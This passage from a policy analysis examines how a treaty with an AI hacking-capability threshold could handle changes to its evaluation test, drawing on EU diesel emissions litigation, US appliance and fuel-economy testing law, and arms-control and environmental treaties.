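The conformity factor was 2.1 for a transitional period, which gave a limit of 168 mg/km, and 1.5 after that, which gave 120 mg/km. The Commission said the extra 0.5 was justified by the uncertainty of the portable equipment, and promised to review it every year. Manufacturers could ask for the 2.1 factor until January 2020 for new types of car and until January 2021 for all new cars.

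Paris, Brussels and Madrid, which were trying to reduce air pollution by restricting traffic, asked the EU's General Court to annul these values, and it did so in December 2018. According to the court's press release, *The General Court upholds the actions brought by the cities of Paris* (2018), the judges reasoned that the 80 mg/km limit was an essential element of the regulation, so the Commission had no power to amend it. The regulation already required cars to meet that limit in real driving, which included the road test, so the Commission changed the limit by multiplying it for the test. The court left open whether technical constraints could justify some adjustment. But it held that with a gap this large, nobody could know from the road test whether a car met the Euro 6 standard.

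The court annulled only the values and left the rest of the road-test rules in force. The Commission had defended its factors as merely statistical and technical corrections, so Tatì (2020), in *Cities' Legal Actions in the EU*, describes the court as choosing concrete consequences over form.

The Commission, Germany and Hungary appealed to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court. Before the judges decided, the *Opinion of Advocate General Bobek delivered on 10 June 2021* set out and answered the Commission's case. An Advocate General gives the court independent advice that it need not follow.

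The Commission accepted that the limit was an essential element but denied having changed it. The regulation did not specify how to check emissions, so the Commission thought the General Court had confused the method of checking the limit with the limit itself. The General Court had conceded that the limit was legally unchanged, which is why it called the amendment "de facto". The Commission's best argument was that the road test was added to the laboratory test, so adding it could not make approval easier, however lenient it was. A car still had to meet 80 mg/km in the laboratory, and now had to pass the road test as well.

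Bobek agreed that a conformity factor, taken by itself, is a technical detail of the kind the Commission may decide. But if the values for a test are lenient enough, officials can no longer check the legislature's limit, or cars exceed it in practice and still pass. The Commission could then change the limit without admitting it. Whether a given factor is that lenient is a question of fact. The General Court had answered that question, and Bobek saw no sign that the court had distorted the evidence. He noted that a European Parliament inquiry had reached a similar view, calling the factor in effect a blanket exemption from the limits for a considerable time.

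Bobek answered the argument about two tests by asking which earlier situation the Commission was comparing its rules with. Diesel cars in 2016 were emitting far more than 80 mg/km on the road while passing the only test there was, so a cap of 168 mg/km was probably an improvement in practice. But the legal limit had been 80 mg/km all along, on the road as well as in the laboratory. Bobek argued that when a regulator discovers that an industry has been breaking a rule, it should restore full compliance. By instead permitting further breaches for several years, the Commission had made the legal situation worse, even if it had improved the situation on the road.

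The Court of Justice never ruled on this. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *The Court of Justice sets aside the judgment of the General Court* (2022), cities can challenge an EU act only if it directly affects their legal position. The General Court had thought that EU law barred cities from restricting cars that had passed the tests. The Court of Justice held that this law governs the sale of new cars and not their later use, so the cities could still restrict traffic and their legal position was not directly affected. Bobek had considered the question close and would have let the cities sue. In January 2022 the Court of Justice set the 2018 judgment aside and dismissed the cities' actions as inadmissible. The annulment never took effect, because the General Court had kept the values in force until at least the end of any appeal. A lawyer can still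 use the reasoning about conformity factors, but can't cite it as settled law.

### Applying the European reasoning to Annex A

The General Court let the Commission's road test stand because the legislature had already required cars to comply in real driving and had told the Commission to keep the tests realistic. A car that emitted 150 mg/km on the road had never met the standard, and the new test only revealed this. The court struck down the tolerance, the other half of the reform, because it raised the legislature's limit of 80 mg/km to 168. The cities had challenged only the tolerance, so the court did not have to answer a carmaker's objections to the road test, but Bobek noted that the court had found no fundamental error in the test's design.

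A delegate can examine a revision of Annex A in the same way, by asking whether the treaty already covered the conditions that the new test reproduces, and then whether the revision substitutes another number for 180. The answer to the first depends on the wording:

| Wording of the treaty | Company's model before the revision | Effect of the revised test |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional clause (attacker with $100 per attempt) | In breach, though nobody knew | Reveals the breach |
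| Score clause | Compliant | Turns a legal model into an illegal one |
| Sample clause ("as determined under Annex A") | Depends on the reading | Disputed |

Under the conditional clause, the red line depends on what an attacker with a given budget could get the model to do, so revising the test takes away nothing the company was entitled to. Under the score clause, the red line is defined by the test score itself, so a new test changes the model's legal situation. That alone doesn't make the revision improper, because states may have agreed to let the panel change the rule this way, but the panel should then acknowledge that it is changing the rule.

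Bobek's distinction therefore favours stronger tests only when the treaty contains an equivalent of "real driving", and the sample clause doesn't. Negotiators who want future improvements to count as procedural could choose the conditional clause and, like the EU regulation, instruct the panel to adapt the test when it no longer reflects the stated conditions. There would still be arguments about details, because a hacking test has to fix a budget and a set of tools, just as a road test has to fix a route and a range of speeds.

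The second question applies to tolerances. Suppose the panel adopts the ten-million-token test but wants to soften its effect, so it copies the Commission and multiplies the 180-minute limit by 2.1 for some years and by 1.5 after that. Models would then be legal up to 378 minutes, and later up to 270. The company's model, at 210, would be legal throughout. If other models gained as much from the new test as this one did, 378 minutes on the new test corresponds to 270 on the old one, and 270 on the new to about 193 on the old. The panel would have loosened the treaty while adopting a tougher test. It also couldn't use the Commission's reply about two tests, because the revised annex replaces the old one and a model no longer has to pass both.

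A multiplier of exactly 1.4 is harder to judge. It would set the limit at 252 minutes on the new test, which is equivalent to 180 on the old one. Under the conditional clause, this would allow models that the treaty forbids, just as the Commission allowed cars at 168 mg/km. Under the score clause, it would preserve what the states agreed to, and some statutes require this kind of adjustment whenever a test changes.

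A statistical rule can also create a tolerance. If a breach required the whole confidence interval to be above 180 minutes, Claude Opus 4.5 would have passed with an estimate of about 1.8 times the limit. If states agreed to such a rule at the start, it is part of their bargain. If the rule came later, as an allowance for uncertainty, the panel would be doing what the Commission did with its extra 0.5, but on a larger scale. The panel would need to show that the allowance is no bigger than the uncertainty requires, and reduce it as measurements improve. Under the General Court's reasoning, an allowance changes the limit, whatever the panel calls it, if it is so wide that a pass no longer indicates compliance.

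### Where the comparison with Europe fails

The General Court could annul the Commission's values because the EU is a single legal order, in which the legislature ranks above the executive and the courts decide which elements of a law are essential. A treaty among states has no such ranking unless the parties create one. The states that write the limit also have to obey it, and they will probably choose the panel of experts that revises the annex. Unless they have all accepted a court's authority, nobody can annul the panel's revision while keeping the rest of the annex in force. "Essential element" would also mean nothing in a treaty that didn't use that term or a similar one. Delegates who want the distinction should list the essential elements in the text, and the token budget is an obvious candidate.

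A change labeled substantive is also harder to adopt under a treaty. When EPA lost *Appalachian Power*, it could still propose the same monitoring openly, take public comments and adopt it over the companies' objections. The European legislature could likewise have voted for 168 mg/km. Under a treaty, the same label may mean a new round of ratification, in which each government can refuse to be bound. Whatever the merits, states that want the stronger test will therefore have a strong motive to call the change procedural, and states that dislike it will have an equally strong motive to call it substantive.

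Evaluators of AI models also lack the kind of evidence that made the European case clear. Once the scandal broke, anyone with portable equipment could measure a car's emissions on ordinary roads and compare them with the 80 mg/km limit. A panel that wants to know what a realistic attacker could do with a model has to make assumptions about the attacker, preferably before one appears. Its opponents can always argue that it assumed too much money or skill, and a court would find that much harder to check than a car's emissions.

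The complaint in the sample treaty is also the reverse of the one in Europe. Paris, Brussels and Madrid objected that the Commission had made the line too loose, and nobody in that case argued that a harder test was unfair to the companies that had to pass it. A government defending its company's 150-minute model is in the same position as the American power companies in *Appalachian Power*. That case, which the agency lost, is the better guide to the government's complaint.

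## Whether to move the threshold when the test changes

A panel that adopts a tougher test still has to decide whether to change the limit. In the sample treaty, the parties can keep the limit of 180 minutes and accept that the company's model, at 210 on the new test, is now illegal. They can *re-base* the limit, which means changing it in proportion to the change in results, so that the same models pass and fail as before. If every model's result rose 40%, the new limit would be 252 minutes and the company's model would stay legal. Or they can keep the old test for the existing commitment and use the new one only for later commitments.

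Lawmakers have faced this choice before. American law has long required a form of re-basing for household appliances and car fuel economy. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change instead kept the old methods for existing commitments.

### How American law resets a refrigerator standard

The US Department of Energy limits how much electricity a new refrigerator may use in a year, and it also writes the test. Section 6293 of Title 42 of the U.S. Code, *Test procedures*, requires the department to determine how much any amended test would change the measured energy use of the products it covers, which amounts to a compulsory bridging study. If the results would change, the department must amend the standard in the same proceeding. It uses the new test to measure a representative sample of products that only just meet the existing standard, and the average result becomes the new standard.

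This formula leaves little room for dispute about the number, but any limit based on an average will put some products over it that met the old one. Imagine three AI models that all scored exactly 180 minutes on an old test and then rose by 11%, 29% and 55% on a new one, as Claude Opus 4.5, o3 and GPT-5 did in METR's January revision. They would now score about 200, 232 and 279 minutes. The new limit would be the average, 237, so the third model would exceed it even though all three had the same score on the old test. Appliance law avoids this by treating products that met the old standard, and later versions that perform the same, as meeting the new one. That exemption would be riskier for AI because an exempt model can run on any number of machines for as long as somebody keeps the files, whereas exempt refrigerators eventually wear out.

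The department's power to re-base doesn't affect its separate duty to issue new standards. If it wants more efficient refrigerators, it has to issue a new standard and can't get them by changing the test.

The Department of Energy has sometimes avoided re-basing by delaying the new test. Its refrigerator test adds a fixed 84 kilowatt-hours a year for an automatic icemaker, assuming that a household uses 1.8 pounds of ice a day. Field studies later found a median of 0.59 pounds, or about 28 kilowatt-hours a year. The Department of Energy (2019) first proposed adopting the lower figure and adjusting the standards to match. The final rule, the Department of Energy's *Energy Conservation Program* (2021), adopted the figure but left the standards alone, although its opening summary still describes them as adjusted. Manufacturers don't have to use the new figure until new standards take effect.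 According to the Department of Energy's *Refrigeration Products* page, compliance with those standards begins in January 2029 or January 2030, depending on the product. Manufacturers can therefore keep using a figure three times as high as the corrected one for more than seven years after the final rule.

The same rule shows that re-basing on an average can favour some manufacturers over others. The appliance industry had proposed a new equation for the energy refrigerators use in defrosting. For models with the freezer at the bottom, the industry's data showed changes from a 1.4% fall to a 5.4% rise. The average was a rise of only 0.8%, but the trade association asked for the standard to be 2.5% looser. Samsung objected that the equation would raise results for refrigerators with variable-speed compressors and lower them for those with single-speed compressors. The Department of Energy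 left out the equation because its expected effect was small and Samsung had raised serious doubts about whether it was representative. A scaffold that suits one company's models would cause the same problem in Annex A, since moving the limit by the average gain would still leave that company's models worse off than its rivals'.

### Converting the result instead of the limit

When the test changes, US fuel-economy law adjusts the test results rather than the limit. One agency sets standards in miles per gallon, and EPA tests the cars. Section 32904 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code (*Calculation of average fuel economy*) requires EPA to test passenger cars with the procedures it used for 1975 models, "or procedures that give comparable results". EPA may modernise the test, but it must convert the results to make them comparable with those from 1975. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court,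 explained in *Texas Corn Producers v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2025) that this stops EPA from changing the strictness of the other agency's standards "through a backdoor".

That case was about a change of test fuel. EPA's newer test petrol is 10% ethanol and holds less energy, so the same car travels fewer miles on a gallon. EPA corrects for this with a factor, which is the percentage by which it assumes mileage falls for each 1% drop in the fuel's energy. If the new petrol held 3% less energy, a factor of 1.0 would mean that EPA assumed the car lost 3% of its mileage and added that back. With a factor of 0.81, EPA would add back only 2.4%, so a car that really lost 3% would be given a slightly lower mileage than it got on the old petrol. EPA chose 0.81 in 2024. Farm groups and fuel sellers, who lose business when cars burn less petrol, argued that the true figure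 for modern engines was close to 1.0. They estimated that the error made the standards about half a per cent stricter.

The Fifth Circuit struck the factor down in June 2025. EPA had tested eleven vehicles and used the results from ten, whose individual factors ranged from 0.44 to 1.05. One group of critics calculated that such a small sample was consistent with any average between 0.42 and 1.20, and EPA's own 1995 guidance had called for at least 75 to 100 vehicles. Restoring the excluded vehicle and dropping another that had shown a fault warning during its test would have raised the factor from 0.81 to 0.90. The judges ruled against EPA because it had failed to answer these criticisms, without deciding which value was right. They also cancelled the switch to the new fuel for fuel-economy tests. A treaty panel that can't defend its conversion factor may likewise have to return to the old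 test.

Under a treaty, the panel would divide each new result by the conversion factor and compare it with 180. If one factor applies to every model, this gives the same verdicts as multiplying the limit by that factor. This method would appeal to a panel that controls only the annex, but fewer people would notice the adjustment than a change to the limit. A rough factor would also do more harm under a treaty than it does in car regulation. A carmaker has to meet its limit only on average across its fleet, so errors for single vehicles partly cancel out, whereas each AI model gets its own verdict.

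### Old methods for old commitments

The United Nations' Kyoto Protocol (1997) limited the greenhouse gas emissions of developed countries from 2008 to 2012. Article 5 required the parties to review their methods for estimating emissions and the weights that convert other gases into an equivalent amount of carbon dioxide. But they could apply a revision only to "any commitment period adopted subsequent to that revision". The parties had adopted the 2008–2012 commitments in 1997, so a better method agreed in 2005 couldn't affect whether a country had met them, even though the period didn't begin until 2008.

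The parties froze the methods even though their targets already gave them some protection against revisions. Most targets were percentages of a country's own emissions in 1990, so if a new method had raised every estimate by 10%, the permitted amount would have risen by 10% too. The effects could still be uneven, since a country that had cut methane but not carbon dioxide would look better under a revision that gave methane more weight. An AI treaty could get similar protection by setting its limit relative to a reference model. A limit of 1.3 times GPT-5's result would have been about 180 minutes on METR's old test and about 280 on the new one. But whether any other model exceeded the limit would then depend on how much the revision changed GPT-5's result.

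Kyoto's freeze also had an end date, because its commitments covered only five years. The ban in the sample treaty has no end date, so the same rule would keep the first version of Annex A in force until states adopted a new commitment. Even five years would be too long, because the old test would run out of hard tasks long before then. At the pace METR measured in January, time horizons would grow about sevenfold in one year and roughly 15,000-fold in five. One-year commitments might work if governments were willing to negotiate that often.

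### Re-basing the 180-minute limit

Suppose states had agreed on 180 minutes with METR's original test as Annex A, and the panel then replaced it with the January 2026 version. Appliance law would have the panel retest models just under the limit. The closest, at 173 minutes, had no new result in January, so the panel could use the three models closest to the limit that have both results and were leading models in 2025:

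| Model | Old result (minutes) | New result (minutes) | Ratio | Verdict on the old test, limit 180 | Verdict on the new test, limit 180 | Verdict on the new test, limit 235 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 1.29 | Compliant | Compliant | Compliant |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 1.55 | Compliant | In breach | Compliant |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 1.11 | In breach | In breach | In breach |

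The limit of 235 comes from the geometric mean of the ratios, which is the cube root of their product:

(1.29 × 1.55 × 1.11)^(1/3) ≈ 1.30

180 × 1.30 ≈ 235

The re-based limit restores all three old verdicts, but it rests on only three models. If they were a random sample of models near the line, the 95% confidence interval for the factor would run from about 0.86 to 1.98, giving limits from 154 to 357 minutes. GPT-5 would be illegal at the bottom of that range, and Claude Opus 4.5 would be legal at the top. A court that rejected EPA's ten vehicles would be unlikely to accept three models. Re-basing could also still ban some models that used to comply. A model that scored 173 on the old test would be banned if its result rose by more than 36% on the new one, and GPT-5's rose by 55%.

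The new limit also depends on which models are compared. With all five newer models included, it would be 221 minutes, which still restores the old verdicts. Adding the two old versions of GPT-4, whose results fell sharply, brings it down to 173. The panel would then be lowering the limit while trying to keep it constant, and GPT-5 would be banned after all.

Those two models also show why no single factor fits the whole range. Suppose the treaty required companies to report any model that scored above five minutes, as both did on the old test. Multiplying that limit by 1.30 would raise it to 6.5 minutes, although both models score under four on the new test. Keeping both above the limit would require a factor below 0.7.

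A curve does somewhat better. Fitting a straight line to the logarithms of all seven pairs of results gives

new limit = 0.346 × (old limit)^1.261

This changes a limit of 180 minutes to about 241 and a limit of five minutes to about 2.6, and it restores the old verdicts at both. But it changes a limit of 100 minutes to only 115, which would ban o3, a model that complied with 94 minutes on the old test but has 121 on the new one. The cruder factor of 1.30 would have raised that limit to 130, and o3 would still comply. The panel should therefore re-base each threshold using models close to it, and then check the verdicts one by one.

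### Constant burden or constant danger

Re-basing keeps the burden on states roughly constant, because they have to ban the same models as before. The main objection is that it may not keep the danger constant. If a fair test shows that the company's model can do 210 minutes of skilled hacking, raising the limit to 252 minutes means approving a model now known to be more capable than the treaty was meant to allow.

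Appliance law doesn't have this problem, because the department's finding that households used less ice than it had assumed didn't show that any refrigerator was dangerous. Re-basing on a poor average might waste some electricity, and the department can correct that in its next standard. A red line exists because states consider what lies beyond it intolerable, so a mistake or a seven-year wait would do more harm. The objection is strongest if the panel re-bases repeatedly. Five revisions that each raised results by 30% would take the limit from 180 minutes to about 11 hours, without any state having voted to permit an 11-hour model.

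Defenders of re-basing can reply that the old number may have made sense only on the old test. Suppose a hospital treats any reading above 38 degrees as a fever and then discovers that its thermometers read one degree low. If its doctors took the 38 from a textbook, they should keep it and buy better thermometers. But if they chose 38 because their own patients fell seriously ill above that reading, accurate thermometers will show 39 for the same patients, and the doctors should raise the threshold. Negotiators might likewise have chosen 180 minutes because models scoring below that on the one-million-token test had been in wide use without serious harm. The equivalent number on the new test would be higher, and keeping 180 would ban models with a good record.

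The negotiators might instead have based the threshold on the danger. If security experts had advised that a skilled person needs about three hours to break into a typical water company, the 180-minute threshold referred to a real ability that the old test underestimated. Re-basing would then allow exactly what the negotiators meant to prevent. Or the number may have been a political compromise with no technical basis, like the 150-kiloton limit in the nuclear test treaty. In that case, the argument for re-basing rests on what states consented to, not on safety.

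Re-basing is easiest to defend when a revision changes the task mix, the statistics or the software. METR mainly changed the task mix, so o3's rise from 94 to 121 minutes is weak evidence that anyone had underestimated what o3 could do to a real target. The sample panel instead gave models ten times as many tokens and better tools. If real attackers have both, the higher result is some evidence of greater danger. The panel also couldn't use METR's factor of 1.30 for this kind of revision and would need its own bridging study.

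When the negotiating record doesn't show why the limit was chosen, evidence of real-world harm could settle whether to move it. With METR's figures, the two limits disagree only about models that score between 180 and 235 minutes on the new test, so investigators should start with those. They could examine known attacks to see whether such models did work that the attackers couldn't have done without them. Companies' records of misuse could show how many tokens attackers use per attempt and which tools they add. If most stop at around one million tokens, the old test reflected the danger well enough, and re-basing the limit to 235 is reasonable. If they routinely use ten million, the new test reflects the danger better, and the limit should stay at 180. The panel could also commission trials in which teams of known skill attack copies of real networks, some with the model and some without.

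A clean record would be limited evidence of safety. Suppose five models in that band have each been in use for two years, and investigators have found no serious attack that depended on any of them. With only ten model-years of data, the true rate could be as high as 0.3 attacks per model per year (the upper end of a 95% interval). The record may also reflect the company's monitoring, which no longer helps once somebody steals the model or the company publishes its weights. And if attackers have only recently acquired better tools, the past two years would be of little help in predicting the next two.

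For hacking that causes limited and repairable damage, a panel might accept that uncertainty and re-base the threshold for a fixed period while states decide whether they still want the old line. For biological weapons, one event could be the catastrophe the treaty was written to prevent, and the panel could not safely wait long enough to build a reassuring record. The safer course there is to keep the number and require anyone who wants to raise it to show that the negotiators calibrated it to the old test.

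## Which changes need the consent of every state

Somebody needs the power to approve a panel's decision, whether the panel raises the token budget, re-bases the limit or leaves both alone. Drafters can give that power to experts, to the member states by vote, or to every state's parliament. Several existing treaties sort changes in advance and send different kinds to different bodies. It helps to agree on the categories early, because states have less reason to fight over how to classify a revision when they don't yet know whose model it will ban.

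### The two routes in the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans chemical weapons and has detailed annexes, including lists of chemicals that member states must control. Article XV sets out two routes for changing the treaty. The harder one, a full amendment, needs a special conference, which meets only if a third of the members support considering the proposal. A majority of all members must vote for the amendment and none may vote against it. Once every state that voted in favour has ratified it, the amendment binds all members, including those that abstained or did not attend. Even this route therefore does not require every state's active consent. In a treaty with forty members, 21 votes and 21 ratifications could bind the other 19 if none of them voted against the amendment.

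The simplified route is for annex changes "related only to matters of an administrative or technical nature". No state has to ratify these. They take effect if the convention's executive council recommends them and no member objects within 90 days. If a member objects, the proposal goes to the conference of all members.

Besides using the word "technical", the drafters specified some changes that always take the simplified route and some that never do. Every change to the lists of chemicals takes it, however large its effect. Changes to some other parts of the annexes can't, including the rules for challenge inspections, in which one state demands an inspection of a site in another. Those rules look procedural because they govern how inspectors work, but they also decide when foreigners may enter a military base, and governments presumably wanted a firm veto over that.

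A change on the simplified route can still have substantial effects. In March 2018 somebody used a nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury, and a second exposure followed in nearby Amesbury that June. One person died, and the chemical was not on any of the convention's lists. The Canada Treaty Series' *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2023) reproduces the two resulting decisions of 27 November 2019. One, titled "Technical change", added two families of chemicals that the United States, Canada and the Netherlands had proposed. The other added further nerve agents and related compounds that Russia had proposed. Both decisions went to the conference because a state had objected in each case.

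These chemicals went on Schedule 1, the strictest list. A member may make a Schedule 1 chemical only for research, medicine or protection against chemical weapons, may hold no more than a tonne of all such chemicals together, and has to declare its production and admit inspectors. The "technical change" created these new duties for the added chemicals without any parliament having to approve them. It did not move the red line, because the convention already banned the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, listed or not. The attack in Salisbury was therefore illegal even before these chemicals were listed.

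An AI treaty could copy this only if it also had a general prohibition that didn't depend on its annex. Under an ability clause or a conditional clause, Annex A would work like the list of chemicals, because the ban would exist without it. Under a score clause, there would be no ban apart from the annex, so a simplified change could change the red line.

### Ozone limits that change without ratification

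The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, lets countries change much more by vote. It gives each chemical an ozone-depleting potential, the damage a tonne of it does compared with a tonne of a standard refrigerant. Officials calculate how much a country has used by multiplying the tonnes of each chemical by its potential and adding up the results. A mistake in a chemical's potential therefore distorts the measurement for every country that uses that chemical.

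Article 2 of the protocol lets the parties adjust these values, according to the current text published by UNEP, the UN's environment programme. They can use the same procedure to change the limits on production and consumption and the dates when those limits apply, according to the text from METI, Japan's industry ministry. States must receive a proposal at least six months before the meeting, and the parties must first seek consensus. If they can't reach it, a two-thirds majority is enough, as long as it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other countries voting.

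Decisions to adjust the Montreal Protocol "shall be binding on all Parties", according to the clause quoted in *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*, and normally take effect six months after states receive formal notice. States do not have to ratify them and cannot opt out. In practice, too, the 1992 adjustments bound every party, according to the *Montreal Protocol Handbook*. After the next round, the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996) announced that changes to three annexes would enter into force for all parties on 5 August 1996.

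The parties have used this power for very different kinds of changes. *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* records that in 1995 they corrected a measurement by cutting the value for methyl bromide, a pesticide, from 0.7 to 0.6. They also lowered a percentage in the cap on one group of refrigerants from 3.1 to 2.8. Two years later they moved the end of most methyl bromide use in developed countries from 2010 to 2005, which took five years away from farmers who had planned around the old date.

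The 1995 correction didn't make the methyl bromide limit any stricter, because the limit was a percentage of each country's own 1991 use. For a country that used 1,000 tonnes that year, the baseline fell from 700 units to 600, and its current use, measured in the same units, fell by the same proportion. The value assigned to each chemical matters more when a limit combines several. In 2016 the parties agreed on such a limit for hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), refrigerants that warm the climate. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (2024) gives each HFC a warming value, in tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of gas, and lets the parties adjust those values later without ratification.

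Suppose a developed country used 1,000 tonnes a year of HFC-134a in the baseline years and now uses 1,200 tonnes of HFC-32, a milder gas. The figures below leave out a smaller allowance for older refrigerants:

| | HFC-32 at its present value | HFC-32 raised by 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline (1,000 tonnes × 1,430) | 1,430,000 | 1,430,000 |
| Limit for 2024 to 2028 (60% of baseline) | 858,000 | 858,000 |
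| Current use (1,200 tonnes × value) | 810,000 | 891,000 |
| Verdict | Compliant | In breach |

A new number in an annex has put the country in breach, although its behaviour hasn't changed and the limit is still 60%. The same thing happened to the company whose model went from 150 minutes to 210. The difference is that parties to the Kigali Amendment ratified a text that explicitly lets a meeting change those values.

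The meeting cannot bring a new chemical under the Montreal Protocol's controls by itself. Adding HFCs required a full amendment, which needed 20 ratifications to enter into force and binds only the states that ratify it. By contrast, states can add chemicals to the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists by the simplified route. The difference is probably because the Montreal Protocol has no general ban behind its lists. A chemical that isn't listed is legal, so listing it creates a new obligation.

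### New methods for nuclear inspectors

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had to sort its own changes in the 1990s. Under an agreement with each state that has no nuclear weapons, its inspectors check that the state doesn't divert nuclear material to make them. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had been working on a bomb at both declared and undeclared sites. The agency drew up stronger measures, and its secretariat presented them in two parts in June 1995.

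Part 1 contained measures that the secretariat believed existing agreements already allowed. Part 2 contained measures that needed new legal authority, which each state would grant by signing an Additional Protocol. According to the IAEA's *Additional Protocol* page, Part 1 included satellite imagery and earlier information about nuclear plant designs, while Part 2 included information about and access to every stage of a country's nuclear industry, from mines to waste.

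Environmental sampling appeared in both parts. Inspectors wipe surfaces or collect soil, water and plants, and a laboratory checks the samples for traces of nuclear work. In field trials, the method picked up clear signs of a nuclear fuel reprocessing plant from 30 kilometres away, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (1996). The secretariat held that inspectors could already use it anywhere they had a right to be, but using it elsewhere required new authority.

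Whether a state had to consent therefore depended on where inspectors used a technique, not on how powerful it was. A wipe taken inside a declared plant might expose a violation that years of checking the accounts had missed, and the state would have no legal complaint. The same wipe at a university laboratory that inspectors had no right to enter needed the state's agreement. In AI tests, the assumed attacker corresponds to the site. A cleverer prompt or a better scaffold, used as that attacker could use it, is like a more sensitive laboratory analysis, while giving the attacker fifty times as much money is like sending inspectors to a new site.

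The IAEA's sorting was partly for convenience, though. *Strengthened Safeguards System Progress Report* explains that the agency split the programme because it was unclear how soon states would approve all of it. In some cases, the secretariat also asked for new authority it might not have needed. It thought existing agreements might already entitle it to some of the information it wanted about uranium outside normal safeguards, but it put the whole request in Part 2. This cautious choice avoided a fight over the agency's powers when it needed states' cooperation.

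Getting each state's consent was slow. Van Moyland reported in *The IAEA's Safeguards Programme '93+2'* (1996) that Germany and Japan resisted most, mainly over inspections of places with no declared nuclear material. Both worried about commercial secrets, and Germany also pointed to its constitutional limits on searches. The agency's board approved a model protocol in May 1997. By the end of March 2023, protocols were in force with 141 states and Euratom, the European nuclear body, and another 13 states had signed without bringing theirs into force. A state with something to hide could refuse to sign. If an AI treaty put every stronger test through this process, the models in question would be obsolete long before all the signatures were collected.

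### What two draft AI treaties would do

The draft treaty from the website If Anyone Builds It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Its revision article is much like the chemical convention's. Under *Treaty Revision Process*, the treaty's technical secretariat could change definitions and methods with a majority vote of the executive council. All member states would have to accept changes to the purpose of an article or to the voting rules. Another paragraph would treat changes as approved if the council recommended them and no state rejected them within 90 days, but it doesn't specify which changes it covers.

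*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a treaty that has the same compute limits but distributes power differently. Its executive council would begin with two members, the United States and China. The technical body could change the compute limits and other definitions, but either member could veto its decisions. If delay would create a security risk, the head of the technical body could change the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

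Requiring council consensus protects Washington and Beijing more than a majority vote would, but it protects every other party less. The two governments could amend the main text of the treaty by agreeing with each other, and the amendment would bind all the other parties. Those states could send recommendations, which the council could ignore. Their only other option would be to withdraw with twelve months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable their large clusters of AI chips. Scher and colleagues defend the small council as a way to keep the treaty flexible, and it would probably be fast. But a parliament in a third country would be accepting future changes to both the annexes and the main text, with no say in either.

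Both drafts base their limits on the computing used in training, so a better elicitation method wouldn't change whether a model is within them. Scher and colleagues would prefer a limit based on what a model can do, but chose compute because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. In their draft, the technical body would still test models trained within the limits, update its methods as it saw fit, and use the results to judge whether the limits should change. They mention that a new prompting method could make an old model perform much better on an important test.

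This arrangement separates two decisions that Annex A combines. If the technical body found a better prompt, it would learn from it immediately, but no model would become illegal until somebody proposed a new number and both council members let it stand. A treaty with a capability threshold could similarly let evaluators publish results from any method while requiring a separate, slower procedure to change the method that decides verdicts.

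Both drafts would also let their technical bodies change the compute limits without a full amendment, even though these seem to be the most important numbers in the treaties. They allow this because the limits are stand-ins for each treaty's real red line, a ban on creating superintelligence. Better algorithms keep making 10^24 operations more dangerous, so a fixed limit would slowly stop serving that ban. In the sample clause, by contrast, the 180-minute figure is itself the red line.

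### A way to sort changes to Annex A

The table below is a synthesis for drafters, and no existing treaty sorts changes to AI tests this way. It combines the idea of naming categories in advance, from the chemical convention, with a binding vote within limits that states have ratified, from the Montreal Protocol, and the distinction between a better instrument and a wider reach, from the IAEA. It assumes a conditional clause in which the attacker can spend up to $100 on computing per attempt.

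| Kind of change | Who approves it | Reason | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting an error | The panel, after notifying every state | States have already agreed what the test should measure | Repairing a checker that rejects correct answers |
| Better elicitation within the agreed conditions | The panel, unless a third of states object within 90 days | The assumed attacker could already do this | A better scaffold that keeps the cost under $100 per attempt |
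| A different misuser or budget | Two-thirds of states, up to a ceiling in the treaty text | Deciding which attackers to guard against is a policy choice | Raising the attacker's budget to $500 per attempt |
| A different ability or threshold | Every state, by full amendment | This is the bargain that parliaments approved | Lowering 180 minutes to 129, or adding tasks on biological weapons |

Only the last row needs the consent of every state. The third is the hardest to place, because raising the attacker's budget can ban as many models as lowering the threshold. It gets a lighter procedure because the facts behind it change quickly, as criminal groups get richer and tools get cheaper. If each update needed forty ratifications, the treaty would nearly always describe an attacker from several years ago.

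The ceiling makes that lighter procedure tolerable. If the text allows the conference to raise the budget only up to $1,000 per attempt, then before ratifying, a parliament can ask which existing models would be illegal at $1,000. It then knows roughly how far the test could change without its consent. An increase beyond the ceiling follows the procedure in the last row.

Some changes seem to belong in one row but fit better in another. Replacing old tasks with new ones is better elicitation if the new ones match the mix of subjects and lengths that states agreed on. If they shift the mix from breaking into websites to attacking power stations, they change the ability being tested. Finding a breach only when a model's whole confidence interval is above the limit belongs with the threshold, even though it sounds like statistics, because it determines who gets the benefit of the doubt.

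The panel would also have to split its original revision. Under the conditional clause, the notes file, the web search and the tenfold token budget all fall in the second row, since ten million tokens cost $50. The treaty's sample clause doesn't mention an attacker, so the best evidence of what states intended is the first version of Annex A. On that evidence, the notes file still fits the second row, but the larger budget belongs in the third. The panel should submit the two for separate decisions, as the IAEA did, so that an objection to the budget doesn't also block a useful tool.

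The number of verdicts a revision changes is a better guide to when it should take effect than to whether it needs every state's consent. A delegate may object that the table ignores this number, since correcting a bug could change ten verdicts while a new threshold might change none. But if every revision that failed an agreed equivalence margin went to a vote of all states, the worst tests would be the hardest to fix, because correcting them changes the most verdicts. If a correction makes several models illegal, their developers need months to withdraw or weaken them, and the treaty can give them that time without putting the correction to a vote.

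### Should loosening need more consent than tightening?

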